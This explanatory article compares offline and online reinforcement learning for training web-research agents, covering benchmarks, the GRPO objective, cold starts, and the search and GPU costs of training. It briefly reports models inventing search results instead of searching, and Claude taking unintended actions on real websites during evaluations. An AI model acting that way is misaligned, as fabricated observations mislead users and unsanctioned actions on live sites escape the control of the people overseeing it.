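# Offline versus online reinforcement learning for training web-research agents

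## What are web-research agents, and what do "online" and "offline" training mean?

A web-research agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web, opening pages and reasoning about them before it gives a final answer. Companies sell these systems as "deep research" assistants. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents by Sang, Xiao and colleagues, Google released the first one under that name, and its early versions followed a pipeline that engineers had designed in advance. OpenAI developed its version from its o3 model and, instead of using a pipeline, trained the model to plan its own search. Research groups have since built open agents, whose weights anyone can download.

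Most open agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on research questions and earns rewards for good answers. While practising, they typically search the live web through commercial services, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced a new agent in December 2026. Searching this way costs money and exposes training to rate limits and outages. Some groups have therefore trained agents "offline", which can mean either training them on saved records of earlier searches or letting them practise in a saved copy of part of the web.

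### One question, step by step

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete run that shows how such an agent works. The agent is asked how many cups of honey must be removed, one at a time, from a gallon of honey before it weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise, with both at 25 °C. The densities must come from a particular openly licensed chemistry textbook.

The agent first writes some brief reasoning, concluding that it needs two densities. It then sends four search queries at once, including "density of honey at 25C". The results include general reference sites, which list honey at 1,415 kilograms per cubic metre and mayonnaise at 910, but the question requires the textbook's figures. The agent therefore adds the textbook's title and publisher to its queries. It then opens a chapter of an introductory chemistry text and asks the page-reading tool for the two densities.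 The tool returns a short summary of the page, which gives 1.420 grams per cubic centimetre for honey and 0.910 for mayonnaise. A gallon holds 16 cups, so the agent needs the smallest whole number $x$ for which $(16 - x) \times 1.420 < 16 \times 0.910$. That gives $x > 5.75$. The agent checks this with a few lines of Python and answers six.

The run has two flaws. The chapter was on a different website from the one in the question, and the agent gave the weight of the full gallon of honey as 22.72 grams, when the actual weight is more than five kilograms. Neither flaw changed the answer, since the units cancel, so a grader that checks only the answer would miss both, but they matter more for a training method that copies whole runs.

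The pattern of thought, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted Google's PaLM model with a few worked examples and gave it three commands for looking things up in Wikipedia and finishing with an answer. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text from which the model continues, so it affects the next action.

Written out, a run is a sequence:

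$$H_T = \Big(q,\; \big(r_t, a_t, o_t\big)_{t=1}^{T-1},\; r_T,\; a_T\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $t$ numbers the steps. At each step, $r_t$ is a thought, $a_t$ is an action such as a search, and $o_t$ is the observation it returns. The last action, $a_T$, is the answer. The full record is a trajectory. In the honey example, $T$ is 5 because the agent runs two searches, opens one page, does one calculation and gives the answer.

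The notation follows Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, who also define the two things that produce a trajectory between them:

$$r_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = \mathcal{E}(a_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next thought and action given everything so far. The environment $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever carries out the action and returns an observation. The model writes the thoughts and actions but not the observations, so the same policy can run against the real web or a substitute.

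Agents differ in their tools. OffSeeker has web search, a page reader, a Wikipedia lookup and a Python interpreter, while OpenResearcher has only three commands: search, open a page, and find a string within it. Reading pages matters a good deal. When Li and colleagues restricted a large model to search results, it answered 43.9% of a difficult question set. Letting it open pages raised that to 56.4%, and adding the find command raised it to 62.2%.

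Serious research questions also take far more tool calls than the honey problem, which needed four. The more than 97,000 trajectories that Li and colleagues generated averaged 53 calls, and the longest had 185. Failed attempts averaged 72 calls and successful ones 38, so the failures don't seem to come from the model stopping early.

### What the benchmarks measure

Much of this research uses the same few question sets. One of them, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the people who wrote the questions confirmed that ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research failed on them. One question of this kind asks for the month a murder trial began. It identifies the trial only through clues: the victim was the parent of someone in a music group,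 the defence lawyer had another client whose case dated from the same years, and a witness was between 8 and 17 years old.

BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, each written by working backwards from a known answer. BrowseComp-Plus takes 830 of the English questions and supplies a fixed collection of documents to search. People have verified that some of these documents support the answers, while others are misleading near-matches. Because every agent can search the same pages, the benchmark helps to separate reasoning from retrieval, a property that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) highlights. That survey also described success on web benchmarks of this sort as near zero, which is now well out of date. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues report 44.6% on BrowseComp for a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current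 standards.

GAIA, the source of the honey question, sets practical tasks that are conceptually simple for people but take a machine several steps of reasoning, browsing and tool use. Studies of web-research agents normally use its text-only subset, which has 103 questions in Li and colleagues' evaluation. xbench-DeepSearch has 100 questions that test searching over many turns. One of them, in Chinese, is what the geometric logo of the outdoor brand Snow Peak depicts (a snowflake). According to *BrowseMaster* (2025), WebWalkerQA tests whether an agent can work through linked pages to reach information several layers down. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. Zhou and colleagues use its text-only part to see whether training on search carries over to problems that need a different kind of reasoning.

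Scoring is similar across all seven. A second language model, the judge, compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer, and the score is the share of questions the agent gets right. The usual measure, pass@1, allows one attempt per question. The number of attempts matters a lot because a model samples its actions, so two runs on the same question can diverge early. The model that generated Li and colleagues' trajectories got 56.7% of attempts right, but it solved 79.2% of the questions at least once in sixteen tries.

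Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Groups use different judges, and some test on only a sample of the questions. *BrowseMaster*, for example, reports results on 200 BrowseComp questions because of limits on its search service. Zhou and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet at 68.3 on GAIA, while Li and colleagues list the same model at 57.6. Scores also vary by chance. On a set of about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly five points, so a lead of two or three points on GAIA or xbench-DeepSearch is weak evidence that one agent is better.

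A short reference answer is also a poor fit when the user wants a report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write long answers with citations and scored its answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to each question. A judge model scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Three ways to train an agent

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good trajectories and train the model to predict the text of those trajectories, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In 2022, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 trajectories with correct answers. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion-parameter model.

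Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of trajectories for the same question, one better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better trajectory relative to the worse one. The model can therefore learn from bad searches as well as good ones, but only from searches that have already been recorded.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes its own attempts, called rollouts. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and an update makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The updated model then produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Most work on web-research agents uses GRPO or a variant of it. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward for a group of rollouts on the same question.

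Sang and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning over imitation because a model that explores may find strategies that appear in no dataset. Complete research trajectories are too expensive to write by hand, they say, and synthetic ones can be no better than the model that generated them. The point about synthetic data seems weaker when a small model learns from a much stronger one, since the teacher may perform far better than the student ever does, but how much weaker would have to be tested.

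Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Zhou and colleagues call DPO an offline reinforcement learning method, but Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it "RL-free" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*. Both terms describe the same procedure, in which the model needs no new rollouts while it learns.

### Three choices behind two words

Anyone who trains a web-research agent has to settle three things:

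- who produces the trajectories: a teacher model, an earlier version of the agent, or the agent as it currently stands;
- where the pages come from: the live web, a stored collection of pages with its own search engine, or a language model that imitates a search engine by writing plausible results;
- which objective the training uses: SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

These choices are mostly independent. A teacher can search the live web or a stored one. DPO can use trajectories from a teacher or from the student itself, and OffSeeker's preference pairs came from its own SFT version. GRPO needs rollouts from the current policy, but those rollouts can use any source of pages.

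"Offline" can refer to how the model learns or to where it searches. Zhou and colleagues use it for the learning, because OffSeeker makes no tool calls while its weights are updated, though its SFT trajectories came from proprietary models that searched the live web. Li and colleagues use it for the search engine, since their teacher model worked in an "offline environment" of 15 million stored documents. They then trained a smaller model by SFT, so OpenResearcher is offline in both senses. Ai2 also uses the word for search, describing "moving search offline during training", but DR Tulu 2 trains with online reinforcement learning throughout.

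The word "simulated" can cause similar confusion. Chen and colleagues call their training environments simulated, but the agent in them retrieves stored documents, including pages fetched from the real web, rather than search results generated by a language model.

| System | Who produced the trajectories | Where the pages came from | Objective | Does the agent search during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
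| OffSeeker, by Zhou and colleagues | Proprietary teacher models, then its own SFT version | Live web, when the trajectories were collected | SFT, then DPO | No |
| OpenResearcher, by Li and colleagues | A teacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B | Stored web | SFT | No |
| DR Tulu, by Shao and colleagues | A teacher, GPT-5, then the current model | Live web | SFT, then a variant of GRPO | Yes, in the reinforcement learning stage |
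| DR Tulu 2, by Chen and colleagues | The current model | Stored web | Reinforcement learning only | Yes |

All four use the live web at some point. Even the stored collections began with it. Li and colleagues used Serper, a paid search service, to gather about 10,000 documents containing the evidence for their questions, and Chen and colleagues fetched pages once while building their environments. The four differ in how often they incur the cost of searching and fetching pages. A stored web incurs it once, when the pages are collected, and a set of fixed trajectories incurs it once per trajectory. Reinforcement learning on the live web incurs it again for every new rollout.

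Zhou and colleagues object that online reinforcement learning is expensive and unstable in a non-stationary environment, where the same search can return different results at different times. Both objections apply mainly to the live web. If an agent practises on stored pages instead, there are no search fees and the pages don't change, though generating rollouts still takes computing time. So a result showing that training on fixed trajectories is cheaper than practising on the live web doesn't settle whether practice itself is worthwhile.

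We can't determine that from the table either. OffSeeker and DR Tulu both start from Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, but OpenResearcher starts from a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, and DR Tulu 2 starts from the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Their training questions also differ. An experiment to measure what practice or the live web adds has to keep the starting model and questions fixed and change one column of the table at a time.

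## How does reinforcement learning on the live web work, and why did most teams choose it?

In February 2025, OpenAI announced an agent trained by reinforcement learning. By the end of that year, developers had trained many of the well-known open agents in a similar way, using real searches.

### One training step

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one of the first open agents to be trained on the live web. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model, and assembled 80,000 questions from existing question-answering datasets. Before training, they sampled ten answers to each candidate question without searching, and discarded the question if any of them contained the right answer. Otherwise the model could have earned rewards from memory without learning to search.

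Each training step samples 256 questions. The model attempts each one 16 times, which produces 4,096 rollouts. In each rollout, it can make up to ten calls to a real search engine and real websites before it has to answer. One step can generate up to about 41,000 tool calls, and the team set up a cluster of 50 servers just to handle them.

Next comes the scoring. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, and Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, describe two agents from Alibaba that share a typical reward:

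$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the judge model accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. The format term rewards the model for formatting its reasoning and tool calls correctly.

DeepResearcher used a cruder reward. It gave −1 for a badly formatted rollout and otherwise the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. F1 can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is "12th Cavalry Regiment", the answer "12th Cavalry" earns 0.8, but the wrong answer "11th Cavalry Regiment" still earns 0.67. The ranking of agents can also depend on the measure. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, an earlier agent called Search-R1 beat DeepResearcher by 45.4 to 39.6 on F1, but DeepResearcher scored higher, 61.9 to 60.0, when a judge model graded the answers.

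### From scores to an update

GRPO expresses the comparison within each group as a number called the advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each failure gets −1. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each, so a rare success has a large effect.

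Some teams leave out the division. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a later Alibaba agent, simply subtracts the mean, which gives ±0.5 in the first example. (The team also compares each rollout with the average of the others, leaving itself out, and that makes it ±0.57.)

The update then changes the model's weights, $\theta$, to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

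$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the text the model itself wrote in rollout $i$, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. The context $c_{i,t}$ is everything before that token, including the question and any pages the agent has read. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollouts and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and their groups of rollouts.

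The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how far the update has moved one token's probability. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the new one gives it 0.33, the ratio is 1.1. Training makes the token more likely when $A_i$ is positive, because a higher ratio then increases the objective, and less likely when $A_i$ is negative.

Clipping limits how far one batch can change the policy. If $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2, for example, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token from a successful rollout has become 20% more likely. The lower limit does the same for decreases in the probability of tokens from failed rollouts. WebSailor and Tongyi DeepResearch both set the upper limit higher than the lower one, which leaves more room for unlikely actions to become common.

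Clipping only matters if a team makes several updates from the same rollouts. DeepResearcher makes one update per batch, and Tongyi DeepResearch always samples from the latest policy, so the ratio is 1 and the update weights each token's gradient by $A_i$. DeepResearcher also subtracts a penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model. The three Alibaba agents omit this penalty.

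The sums in the objective leave out all text returned by the tools. The model still reads this text as part of $c_{i,t}$, but the update doesn't directly raise or lower its probability. Without this mask, a successful run on the honey question would train the model to write out the textbook page. Inventing pages is already a problem. Wu and colleagues found that models with long chains of reasoning sometimes made up search results instead of searching.

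Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a useless search in a successful run earns as much credit as the search that found the answer. This partly averages out, because useless searches turn up in failed runs too. Some teams try to assign credit more finely:

- Kimi-Researcher, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, discounts early steps in long runs. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), step $i$ of a correct run with $T$ steps earns $r\gamma^{T-i}$, where $r$ is the final reward and $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step would earn 0.63 in a ten-step run but only 0.23 in a thirty-step run.
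- The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that writes long reports. Its developers chose PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well a run is going at each token.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group's mean and the group gives GRPO no training signal. WebDancer discards such groups and samples more questions to replace them. This is slow when every rollout has to wait for websites, so Li and colleagues filled the gaps in WebSailor's batches by duplicating groups with both successes and failures. The duplication made training two to three times as fast.

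### Why most teams fine-tune first

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which is the main reason for a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. If a model solves a hard question once in a hundred tries, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. If fine-tuning first raises the success rate to 20%, about 83% of groups will contain both successes and failures.

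The first stage can be small: WebSailor used just over 2,000 trajectories. The team generated trajectories with open reasoning models and kept those that reached the right answer in under 32,000 tokens with more than five tool calls. The reasoning in them was long-winded, and a trajectory with dozens of tool calls could overflow the model's context, so the team replaced the reasoning with a short justification for each action, written by another model. Tongyi DeepResearch adds an earlier stage that continues a base model's pretraining on large amounts of synthetic agent behaviour.

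Li and colleagues tested the cold start by training a 32-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model that went straight to reinforcement learning improved more during training but still scored much lower at the end, with the largest gap on BrowseComp. It also never learned to make as many tool calls.

The evidence from WebDancer is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored only 5% on GAIA after reinforcement learning without a cold start, even with three attempts per question. The same model scored 37.8% with one attempt when they only prompted it to use the tools. Sparse rewards can explain why a model fails to improve, but not why it would get so much worse, so something else probably went wrong in that run, perhaps with the output format.

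A cold start isn't always necessary. DeepResearcher and DR Tulu 2 skipped it, and Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi-Researcher entirely by reinforcement learning. DeepResearcher's rewards were never sparse, because its questions were much easier than BrowseComp's and F1 gives partial credit. Its average score was already about 0.375 when training began. Kimi-Researcher started from one of Moonshot's internal models, which may already have been able to use tools reasonably well. The need for a cold start seems to depend on how often the starting model succeeds, and newer models succeed more often.

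### How the recipe spread

The first open experiments with reinforcement learning for search, including Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch in early 2025, trained mostly on fixed local text collections such as Wikipedia. Training on the live web came slightly later, so the stored webs of 2026 are partly a return to the older approach, on a larger scale and with harder questions.

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025. According to *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI trained the model with "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks", and it learned to backtrack and react to what it found. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that a reasoning model graded the answers, using reference answers for some tasks and rubrics for more open-ended ones. OpenAI's description of the training doesn't specify whether the model practised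 on live pages.

DeepResearcher followed in April, Alibaba's WebDancer in May, and Kimi-Researcher and WebSailor over the next two months. ASearcher, which Zhou and colleagues list as trained by online reinforcement learning alone, appeared in August. DeepDive and WebExplorer came out in September. DeepDive combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and WebExplorer used the standard recipe of SFT followed by GRPO. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch the same month and published its technical report in October.

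| Agent | Released in 2025 | Training before RL | RL algorithm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | April | None | GRPO | Word overlap, with a format penalty |
| WebDancer | May | SFT | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Judge's verdict and format |
| Kimi-Researcher | June | No SFT stage reported | REINFORCE, a simpler and older method | Final outcome, discounted in long runs |
| WebSailor | July | SFT on about 2,000 trajectories | DUPO, a variant of GRPO | Judge's verdict and format |
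| Tongyi DeepResearch | September | Further pretraining, then SFT | A variant of GRPO | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 |

The algorithms changed less than the tasks did. The limit on tool calls per rollout rose from 10 in DeepResearcher to 30 in WebSailor and 100 in WebExplorer. The questions also got harder. OpenAI's o4-mini with browsing tools answered 90.2% of WebDancer's training questions but 47.3% of WebSailor's.

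*WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce hard questions automatically. A language model explores the web from a starting topic and writes a question based on what it finds. It then rewrites the question several times to remove clues that would make good search terms. One question asked for the minute of the winning goal in an FA Cup final and named Manchester United as the losing side. The rewritten version mentions only that a Second Division club beat "a First Division giant". The answer, the 83rd minute, stays the same. Across the dataset, the rewriting cut Claude-4-Sonnet's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1%.

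### Why teams wanted practice on the real web

One advantage of reinforcement learning is that it needs only a question and a correct answer, with no demonstration of the search. Wu and colleagues so saved the questions for which they had no usable teacher trajectory and used them in the reinforcement learning stage.

Reference answers have to be correct, and synthetic ones often aren't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of WebSailor's questions have more than one valid answer, so a judge may mark a correct answer wrong. One sample question in their paper asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the reference answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a mistake. The filter for groups without contrast provides some protection, because if the reference answer is wrong, every attempt will probably fail and the question will be dropped.

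Teams also hoped that practice would let a model surpass its teacher. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* warns that imitation alone tends to produce "mimicry without exploration". A leader of OpenAI's project argued similarly in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future* that optimising directly for the desired outcome works much better than combining models that were not optimised for the whole task. The argument is sound in principle, since the GRPO objective doesn't refer to a teacher. In practice, much of the improvement in WebDancer and WebSailor came from answering questions correctly on the first attempt when the fine-tuned model could already answer them within three, which is useful but isn't the same as discovering new strategies.

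The argument about mistakes seems stronger when the fine-tuning data is cleaner. WebDancer's filters removed trajectories with wrong answers, redundant steps or poor reasoning. A model trained only on the rest sees few examples of a search going badly, though its own searches often will. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own errors and gets a reward if it recovers. Zheng and colleagues describe DeepResearcher changing its query when a result didn't fit the question, and sometimes declining to answer when it had found nothing reliable. These examples were selected, so they show that the model can do this but not how often it does.

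None of these reasons requires the live web, because an agent can also explore, learn from answers alone and recover from its mistakes in a stored collection of pages. The case for the live web is that an agent should train on the noise it will face in use, such as irrelevant results, badly laid-out pages and sites that block automated visitors. Moonshot AI adds that demonstrations depend on particular versions of the tools and generalise poorly when the tools change. This favours methods that make retraining easy, but an agent's weights stop changing once training ends, whichever method produced them.

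Zheng and colleagues make the strongest claim, calling training in real web environments "a fundamental requirement" for robust research agents. Their main evidence comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that need information from beyond Wikipedia. Their agent, DeepResearcher, scored 72.8%, compared with 65.6% for R1-Searcher, which could search the web during the test but had trained on a local collection.

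This comparison can't support so strong a claim. With 125 questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so a gap of 7.2 points could easily be chance. The agents also searched differently during the test. According to the paper, R1-Searcher filtered its search results to Wikipedia and summarised the first three pages, while DeepResearcher could search any site and choose which pages to open. That alone might explain the gap on questions that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

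### Did most teams really train this way?

Zhou and colleagues compare eight earlier systems and list online reinforcement learning for seven of them. The exception is WebShaper, an Alibaba agent. The count is roughly right for 2025, but it overstates how widespread the choice was. One of the seven, Kimi-K2, is a general-purpose model that Zhou and colleagues group with foundation models in their results. WebDancer, WebSailor and Tongyi DeepResearch all come from Alibaba, so they don't represent three independent decisions. The list also omits two MiroThinker agents labelled as DPO-trained, although both appear in the paper's results table.

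"Online" also covers training that uses the live web only in part. The Tongyi team ran its early experiments on a stored 2024 copy of Wikipedia because rate limits on live services were slowing its work. It moved to the live web for final training only after settling on its methods. The team also cites expense and the changing web as obstacles to relying on live training throughout.

Teams were more divided in 2026. OpenResearcher moved to stored pages for generating trajectories, and DR Tulu 2 moved to them for reinforcement learning itself. But two papers from October seem to have trained agents on the live web. *FALCA* (2026) trains an agent that looks for evidence against its own candidate answers. Its rollouts have time limits so that slow webpage visits don't hold up the rest of the batch, which suggests the pages are live. *LexiHorizon* (2026) uses the same search system to train a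 nine-billion-parameter agent and to test it on xbench-DeepSearch, WebWalkerQA and BrowseComp-ZH. Agents normally search the live web on those benchmarks, so this one probably did in training too. Four papers are too few to establish a trend, and when Ai2 announced DR Tulu 2 in December, it still described live search as the usual way to train.

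## What does training on the live web cost?

Developers who train an agent on the live web pay a search service for each query and may pay a second service to fetch pages. They also pay to run a judge model that reads the agent's answers and, often, another language model that summarises the pages. They pay for the GPUs, the processors that run and update the agent's model, including the time those GPUs spend waiting for websites to respond.

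### Search fees

The search bill is the product of five numbers:

$$\text{fees} = S \times Q \times G \times n \times p$$

Here $S$ is the number of training steps, $Q$ the number of questions per step, $G$ the number of rollouts per question, $n$ the average number of paid searches per rollout, and $p$ the price of one search.

Zhou and colleagues ran a pilot to see how large this bill gets. They took an eight-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned and gave it 50 steps of GRPO, with a batch size of 128 and eight rollouts per question. At Serper's price of $1 per 1,000 calls, the searches cost about $350. If the batch size counts questions, the pilot generated 50 × 128 × 8 = 51,200 rollouts. Since $350 buys 350,000 searches, each rollout made about seven. (If the batch size counts rollouts instead, each one made about 55 searches. That seems too many, because DeepSeek-V3.1,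 a far larger model, averaged 11 tool calls on questions from the same dataset.)

The same paper estimates the search fees for three other agents from their published training settings. Assuming 15 searches per rollout, it puts WebExplorer at over $2,918 and DeepDive at over $4,300. ASearcher is much cheaper, at over $360, mainly because Zhou and colleagues assumed only 3.5 searches per rollout, the average from early in its training. That estimate implies about 103,000 rollouts, more than half of WebExplorer's 195,000, which would have cost about $1,540 at 15 searches each. The 3.5 average is probably too low for the later part of the run, since *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes ASearcher's rollouts as very long, with heavy use of search and browsing.

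None of the three estimates includes exploratory runs. The assumed 15 searches could also be too high, since it is twice the pilot's average, or too low, since WebExplorer allowed up to 100 tool calls per rollout. The estimates suggest that a run costs thousands of dollars in search fees, but they are weaker evidence that one agent cost more than another.

The price per search varies too. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) uses a Serper price of $0.50 per 1,000 searches, which would halve all these bills. Search services from the large AI companies cost far more. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) lists base fees per 1,000 searches of $10 to $30 at OpenAI, $14 to $35 at Google and $5 to $18 at Perplexity. At OpenAI's rates, the pilot's searches would have cost between $3,500 and $10,500. These products do more than return links, but a research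 agent has little use for the extra work because it reads the pages itself.

Ai2, which developed DR Tulu, puts search fees for the original version at around $5,000 per full training run. That run had 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 1,024,000 rollouts. At $1 per 1,000 searches, $5,000 would cover five million paid searches, or about five per rollout. That is plausible for an agent limited to ten tool calls, some of which went to a free search engine for academic papers.

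Newer agents search much more. According to Ai2, a single rollout often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate roughly 10 million queries, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 at the two Serper prices. At 100 searches each, 10 million queries cover only 100,000 rollouts, about a tenth as many as DR Tulu's run produced. If each of DR Tulu's rollouts had made 100 searches, the fees would have been about $102,000 at the higher price.

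Teams also pay for the searches in groups that give GRPO no signal. A model with a 1% success rate needs about 13 groups of eight rollouts, on average, to get one that contains both a success and a failure, while a model with a 20% success rate needs about 1.2. A cold start that raises the success rate from 1% to 20% can cut the search bill per useful group by about 90%, provided the rollouts don't get longer.

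### Reading pages and grading answers

The $350 covers only searches. Pages are much longer than search results, and summarising them can be expensive. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), which describes software for training agents, reports about 10,000 tokens per page request. When its developers summarised the pages with a 32-billion-parameter model on one H200 GPU, each training iteration took 2,101.6 seconds. Paying a commercial service to do the same job cut that to 592.1 seconds.

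If a summariser charges $0.25 per million input tokens, reading a 10,000-token page costs $0.0025. With searches at $0.001 each, an agent that opened one such page per search would spend two and a half times as much on reading as on searching.

Shao and colleagues avoided most of this cost when they trained DR Tulu. They fetched pages with Crawl4AI, a free tool, and cut long pages short instead of summarising them. For evaluation, they switched to Jina, a commercial page reader, and found that this made little difference to the results.

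Opening real pages can also cause side effects. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Grading is cheap when the answer is a name or a number, because the judge model reads only a few words, but reports cost more to grade. DR Tulu uses a separate judge call to score each criterion, and it kept up to five changing criteria per question on top of a fixed set. Over 1,024,000 rollouts, the changing criteria alone could require 5.1 million judge calls, roughly as many as the run's paid searches. A larger model, GPT-4.1, also read all eight rollouts for every question at every step and wrote new criteria, which adds another 128,000 calls with long inputs.

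The team also rewarded accurate citations at first, but checking them took so many calls that training slowed greatly. They switched this reward off after 650 steps and brought it back for the last 650, after the agent's citations had got worse.

A free judge can do much of this work. In a 1,000-step test, Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the same model from which they had built DR Tulu. The agent averaged 58.3 on four report-writing benchmarks, compared with 59.6 with the GPT judges and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The open judge still needs GPUs, so some of the cost shifts to hardware.

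### GPU time

Each step of the OffSeeker pilot took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 Nvidia H20 GPUs, so fifty steps used about 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours. DR Tulu's final run used roughly 27,000 GPU-hours over 70 days on 16 H100s, which are more powerful than H20s. The supervised fine-tuning before it took 136 GPU-hours, about 0.5% as much, not counting the cost of getting the example trajectories from GPT-5.

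GPU rental prices vary with the supplier and the length of the contract, so the table uses assumed prices of $2 an hour for an H100 and $1 an hour for an H20. Its last row gives the rental price at which the GPUs would cost only as much as the searches.

| | OffSeeker's pilot | DR Tulu's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 50 | 4,000 |
| Rollouts | 51,200 | 1,024,000 |
| GPU-hours | 1,070–1,600 | 27,000 |
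| GPU cost at the assumed price | $1,070–1,600 | $54,000 |
| Search fees | About $350 | About $5,000 |
| Break-even price per GPU-hour | $0.22–0.33 | $0.19 |

On these assumptions, search fees make up about 8% of the combined bill for DR Tulu and 18% to 25% for the pilot. The exact rental price doesn't matter much, because an H100 would have to rent for less than 19 cents an hour for DR Tulu's searches to cost more than its GPUs.

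This weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that API costs confine large-scale experiments to well-resourced industry laboratories. A group that can't afford $350 for searches probably can't afford 64 GPUs either, and OffSeeker's offline training also used 64 H20s. GPU time is a stronger argument for offline training. At the assumed price, DR Tulu's fine-tuning used $272 of GPU time and its reinforcement learning used $54,000.

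A research group also has to pay for experiments besides the final run. Shao and colleagues trained three versions for 500 steps each to test their choice of grading criteria. Testing the open judge took another 1,000 steps, and a run without the changing criteria took 2,500. The total is 5,000 steps, more than the final run, not counting their experiments with different fine-tuning data.

Search may still become the larger cost for agents that make 100 or more searches per attempt. The hypothetical $102,000 bill above is nearly twice the $54,000 for DR Tulu's GPUs, though longer rollouts would also need more GPU time. In their comparison for DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues put search costs at $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 with stored pages.

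### Paying for GPUs that wait

Some of the GPU bill comes from using the live web. In the same comparison, Ai2 found that a rollout on the live web spent an average of 186 seconds waiting for search results. The GPUs sit idle during that time unless other rollouts are ready to continue.

In the simplest form of training, a step can't finish until its slowest rollout does. With 1,024 rollouts per step, even a 1% chance of getting stuck on a slow website means that about ten rollouts will hold up a typical step. Developers therefore set a time limit, but it's hard to choose a good one. Zhou and colleagues stopped any rollout that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure, which can penalise the agent for a slow server. *VSearcher* (2026), which describes an agent that works with both images and text, allows two and a half hours because running many rollouts in parallel slows them down.

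Slow websites can account for only part of the pilot's long steps. No attempt could last more than ten minutes, but a step took 20 to 30 minutes, so the rest must have gone on other things, such as grading, updating the model and rollouts queuing for a GPU.

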